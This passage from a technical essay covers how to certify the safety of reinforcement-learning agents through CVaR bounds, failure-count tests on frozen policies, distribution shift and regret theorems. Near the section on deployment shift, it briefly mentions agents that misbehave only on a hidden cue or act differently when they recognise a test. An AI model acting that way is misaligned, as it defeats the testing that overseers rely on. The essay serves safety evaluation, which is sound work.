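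Another experiment shows how a policy can have a lower failure rate but a much worse CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC on versions of PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards, with one training run per version. With one hazard, 10% of episodes exceeded the budget and the tail cost was 41. With two hazards, only 6% exceeded it, but the tail cost was 116, so those six episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177.

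### Ten episodes out of a hundred

Each of these CVaR estimates is the average of the ten worst episodes out of 100. That is enough to show that many of the policies are unsafe, because CVaR is never better than the average, and on PointGoal1 the averages of four of the five algorithms were about twice the budget.

The evidence that a policy is tail-safe is much weaker. A locomotion policy that incurs some cost in 3% of episodes would still complete 100 episodes without any cost about 5% of the time. An episode can cost up to 1,000, so a policy with 100 cost-free episodes could have a true tail cost of nearly 300. Without other information about the policy, a tester would need about 1,200 cost-free episodes to show with 95% confidence that its tail cost is at most 25. Cost-free records from three training runs aren't enough either, because each run produces a different policy.

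Tail cost also varies between training runs. SAC-Lagrangian's tail cost on Hopper averaged 97 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 137. A certificate for one policy doesn't apply to a policy that the same algorithm produces from another random seed.

### One failure in a million

A rare enough failure can have little effect on CVaR itself. If a policy that otherwise returns 1 fails completely with probability 10⁻⁶, its CVaR at α = 0.01 falls by 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 10⁻⁴. The fall is at most this large for any other distribution of returns. A training method that compares policies by estimated CVaR would rarely detect the difference. A CVaR of 0.9999 is therefore not enough to reassure someone for whom one such failure is unacceptable.

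The failure has a larger effect on the CVaR when the tail level is smaller. At α = 10⁻⁵ the failure lowers the CVaR by 0.1, and at α = 10⁻⁶ the CVaR is 0. But the number of samples needed to compare two policies with a given gap grows as 1/α, so lowering α from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ multiplies that number by ten thousand.

Testing for the failure directly requires no less data. If a policy fails with probability p per episode, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n is about 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million episodes without a failure. At one hour per episode, that is about 340 years of running, or four months on a thousand machines.

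### Testing a frozen policy

A developer can certify a trained agent without considering how it learned, by stopping all updates, fixing the confidence level and the definition of failure, and running episodes not used in training. If the policy tracks a budget, the starting budget must also stay fixed.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for customers who receive an agent only as a program that takes observations and returns actions. An episode fails if the agent exceeds its safety budget or doesn't complete the task, because counting only safety violations would favour an agent that ends every episode immediately. The paper bounds the failure rate with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) instead uses a normal approximation, whose margin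 of error is proportional to the square root of the observed failure rate. That margin is zero when no failures are observed, so the approximation can't replace the exact method for very safe agents.

To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, GS and colleagues need 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one does, 306 if ten do and 2,275 if a hundred do. They suggest that a tester can start small and add episodes as long as the certificate still looks achievable. This weakens the guarantee, because each number assumes that the tester chose it in advance. Suppose a policy fails exactly 5% of the time, and the tester checks it after 45, 77 and 105 episodes, allowing zero, one and two failures respectively. The policy has about an 18% chance of passing at least one check, instead of the intended 10%.

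Choosing the best of several policies on the same test episodes has a similar effect. A developer who tests 20 versions and keeps one can correct for this by dividing the allowed error probability δ by 20. With δ = 0.05, this only doubles the number of clean episodes needed, from about 3/p to about 6/p.

A failure count also gives a lower bound on CVaR. If n test episodes all return at least a threshold m fixed in advance, then with 95% confidence the probability of a return below m is at most 3/n, and the CVaR is at least m(1 − 3/(αn)).

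Another method uses the whole distribution of returns and doesn't need a threshold m. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived a bound of this kind from the DKW band, and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (2026) states it in a simpler form. It does the opposite of CVaR-UCB. The tester takes a fraction η = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) of the sample, starting with the highest returns, and replaces them with the lowest possible return. With returns between 0 and 1 and η below α, the certified CVaR is

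(1 − η/α) · (empirical CVaR at level α − η).

If η is α or more, the bound is 0. With 100 episodes and 95% confidence, η is 0.12, so this method can't certify anything at α = 0.1 from a test as long as Tetteh and Fleming's.

The table compares the two methods at α = 0.01 with 95% confidence, in the most favourable case, where every test episode returns 1.

| Test episodes | CVaR certified by counting | CVaR certified by the band |
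|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.997 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9997 | 0.88 |

As in the bandit bounds, the band is far too wide in the tail. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) gives rigorous bounds on CVaR and other tail measures from a sample of a fixed predictor's losses. According to *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), these bounds still tend to overestimate the risk, and later work has tightened them.

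For systems that can fail in many ways, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes bounding the probability that a session produces a kind of failure not seen before. The method covers single responses and agents that act over many steps and use tools. It needs one function that recognises failures and another that decides whether a failure is new. A system with a high failure rate could still meet the bound if its failures were all of one familiar kind, so the method suits developers who handle known failures by other means.

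### When deployment differs from testing

A failure-rate certificate covers only the test conditions, but a CVaR certificate also covers some departures from them, because the dual definition of CVaR allows bad outcomes to become up to 1/α times as likely. An agent with a certified CVaR of 0.9 at α = 0.01 therefore has an average return of at least 0.9 in any deployment where no kind of episode is more than 100 times as common as in the tests.

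Suppose 1% of the test conversations with a chatbot involve a hostile user. If the certificate holds, the chatbot's average return is at least 0.9 even when every user is hostile, provided hostile users behave as they did in the tests. The 1% must be a fair sample of such users, and the return must measure what matters in those conversations.

The guarantee concerns the average after the shift, but it also extends to the tail. If deployment makes no kind of episode more than M times as common as in the tests, the CVaR at level α in deployment is at least the CVaR at level α/M in the tests. To guarantee the average over the worst 1% of episodes after a tenfold shift, a developer has to certify the average over the worst 0.1% beforehand.

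The limit of 1/α applies to whole episodes, so it leaves little room for small errors that recur. In Chow and colleagues' version, all the transitions in an episode share this limit. Over 1,000 steps with α = 0.01, each transition can be only about 0.46% more likely than in the simulator if the errors all point the same way.

GS and colleagues' experiments include a shift too large for even a perfect CVaR certificate at α = 0.1 to cover. They evaluated four trained agents on each of three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 10,000 episodes per setting and a maximum acceptable failure rate of 5%. Without noise, two of the twelve policies passed. One was a TRPO-Lagrangian policy for a navigation task, which failed in 2.9% of episodes. When they added random noise to its observations, scaled to 5% of each sensor's range, it failed in 39%. Failures became about 14 times as common, while the certificate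 covers at most a tenfold increase.

If an agent misbehaves only when it meets a particular cue, and the tests never contain that cue, the reweighting factor is infinite and the certificate doesn't apply. The same is true of an agent that recognises tests and acts differently in them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of operating conditions. When they don't, a tester has to reweight them or generate new ones before any of these formulas apply.

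### Which assumptions hold for large neural networks

The table sets the assumptions of Chen's regret theorem for CVaR-UCBVI beside those of a test on a frozen policy.

| Assumption | Regret theorem | Frozen-policy test | Agents with large neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few enough states to count | needed | not needed | false for images or text |
| Training by the algorithm in the theorem | needed | not needed | false for the usual gradient methods |
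| Known reward distributions | needed | not needed | true if simple code computes the reward, rarely if people or a learned model score it |
| Returns in a known range | needed | needed for CVaR, not for counting failures | true if the designer clips the return |
| Fixed environment | needed throughout training | needed from test to deployment, apart from shifts within 1/α | true in many simulators, doubtful after release |
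| Reward that measures the harm | needed for any conclusion about safety | same | depends on the task |

The first two rows alone stop the theorem from applying to a typical deep-learning agent. Results for low-rank MDPs replace the number of states with another condition, but a developer cannot check whether an environment observed only through images satisfies it.

A known range is easy to provide, but a wide one weakens the guarantee. GS and colleagues bound the average reward of their agents with Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin of error is proportional to the range. For the navigation policy above, the average reward was 21.7 and the guaranteed minimum was −278. That margin of 300 implies an assumed range of about 20,000, roughly a thousand times the average.

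Including a disaster in the return also widens its range. Suppose ordinary episodes return between 0 and 1, and a disaster returns −999. After rescaling to [0, 1], all ordinary episodes lie in the top thousandth. An accuracy of 0.1 on the new scale is a hundred times the spread of ordinary returns. Clipping the disaster's return at 0 avoids this, but the disaster then counts as no worse than a poor ordinary episode.

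The last row matters most, and neither a theorem nor a test can check it. GS and colleagues give an example in which they evaluate the same agents under different definitions of harm. With a safety budget of 100, the upper bounds on the failure rate of the TRPO-Lagrangian navigation policy under small adversarial disturbances averaged 3.3%. With a budget of 25, the cost limit used in its training, they averaged 47.5%. Both figures are valid, and which one describes the agent's safety depends on how much cost is acceptable in an episode.

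### The theorems as safety evidence

The best argument for using regret theorems as safety evidence is that they cover the whole learning process, including policies nobody has tested. With a benchmark, they can also give an absolute lower bound on a policy's CVaR. For example, if tests show that an existing controller has a CVaR of at least 0.9, and the learner could have chosen that controller, then the best CVaR available to the learner is at least 0.9, and a policy within 0.05 of the best has a CVaR of at least 0.85.

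Optimistic algorithms can also show that a task is too dangerous. CVaR-UCBVI's estimate of the best CVaR is, with high probability, at least as high as the true one. If this estimate falls below the required level, no policy meets the requirement, and the designer has to change the task or the equipment. Failed training runs can't show that a task is too dangerous. Tetteh and Fleming's methods didn't find a tail-safe navigation policy with a good return in 38 training runs, but one may still exist.

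The lower bounds hold for every learner, including neural networks. They concern the hardest problems in a class, so they don't rule out fast learning on an easy task. But if a developer claims that a method can find a near-best policy for the worst 1% of outcomes on every task of a given size, using fewer episodes than the lower bound allows, either the claim is wrong or the method relies on prior knowledge about the tasks.

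The upper bounds don't apply to the agents people deploy, and where they do apply they take far too many episodes to become useful. For the problem with ten states, the sharpest regret bound is uninformative until about 10¹⁴ episodes. Testing a frozen policy of any size, trained by any method, on only 3,000 fresh episodes can certify a CVaR of about 0.9 at α = 0.01, if every episode returns close to 1. Anyone who can run fresh episodes under realistic conditions therefore gets stronger evidence about the finished agent from testing it than from the regret bound. A policy that narrowly meets its requirement takes many more episodes to certify, but the regret bound doesn't help with that either.

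The test loses its advantage when the agent keeps learning after release, because each update produces a new policy and the old certificate no longer applies. A developer who updates an agent every week and wants 95% confidence in all of a year's certificates together has to divide δ by 52. Showing a failure rate of at most one in a thousand then takes about 7,000 failure-free episodes per update. A regret theorem would cover all the updates at once, but it allows many bad policies along the way and assumes that the environment stays the same all year.
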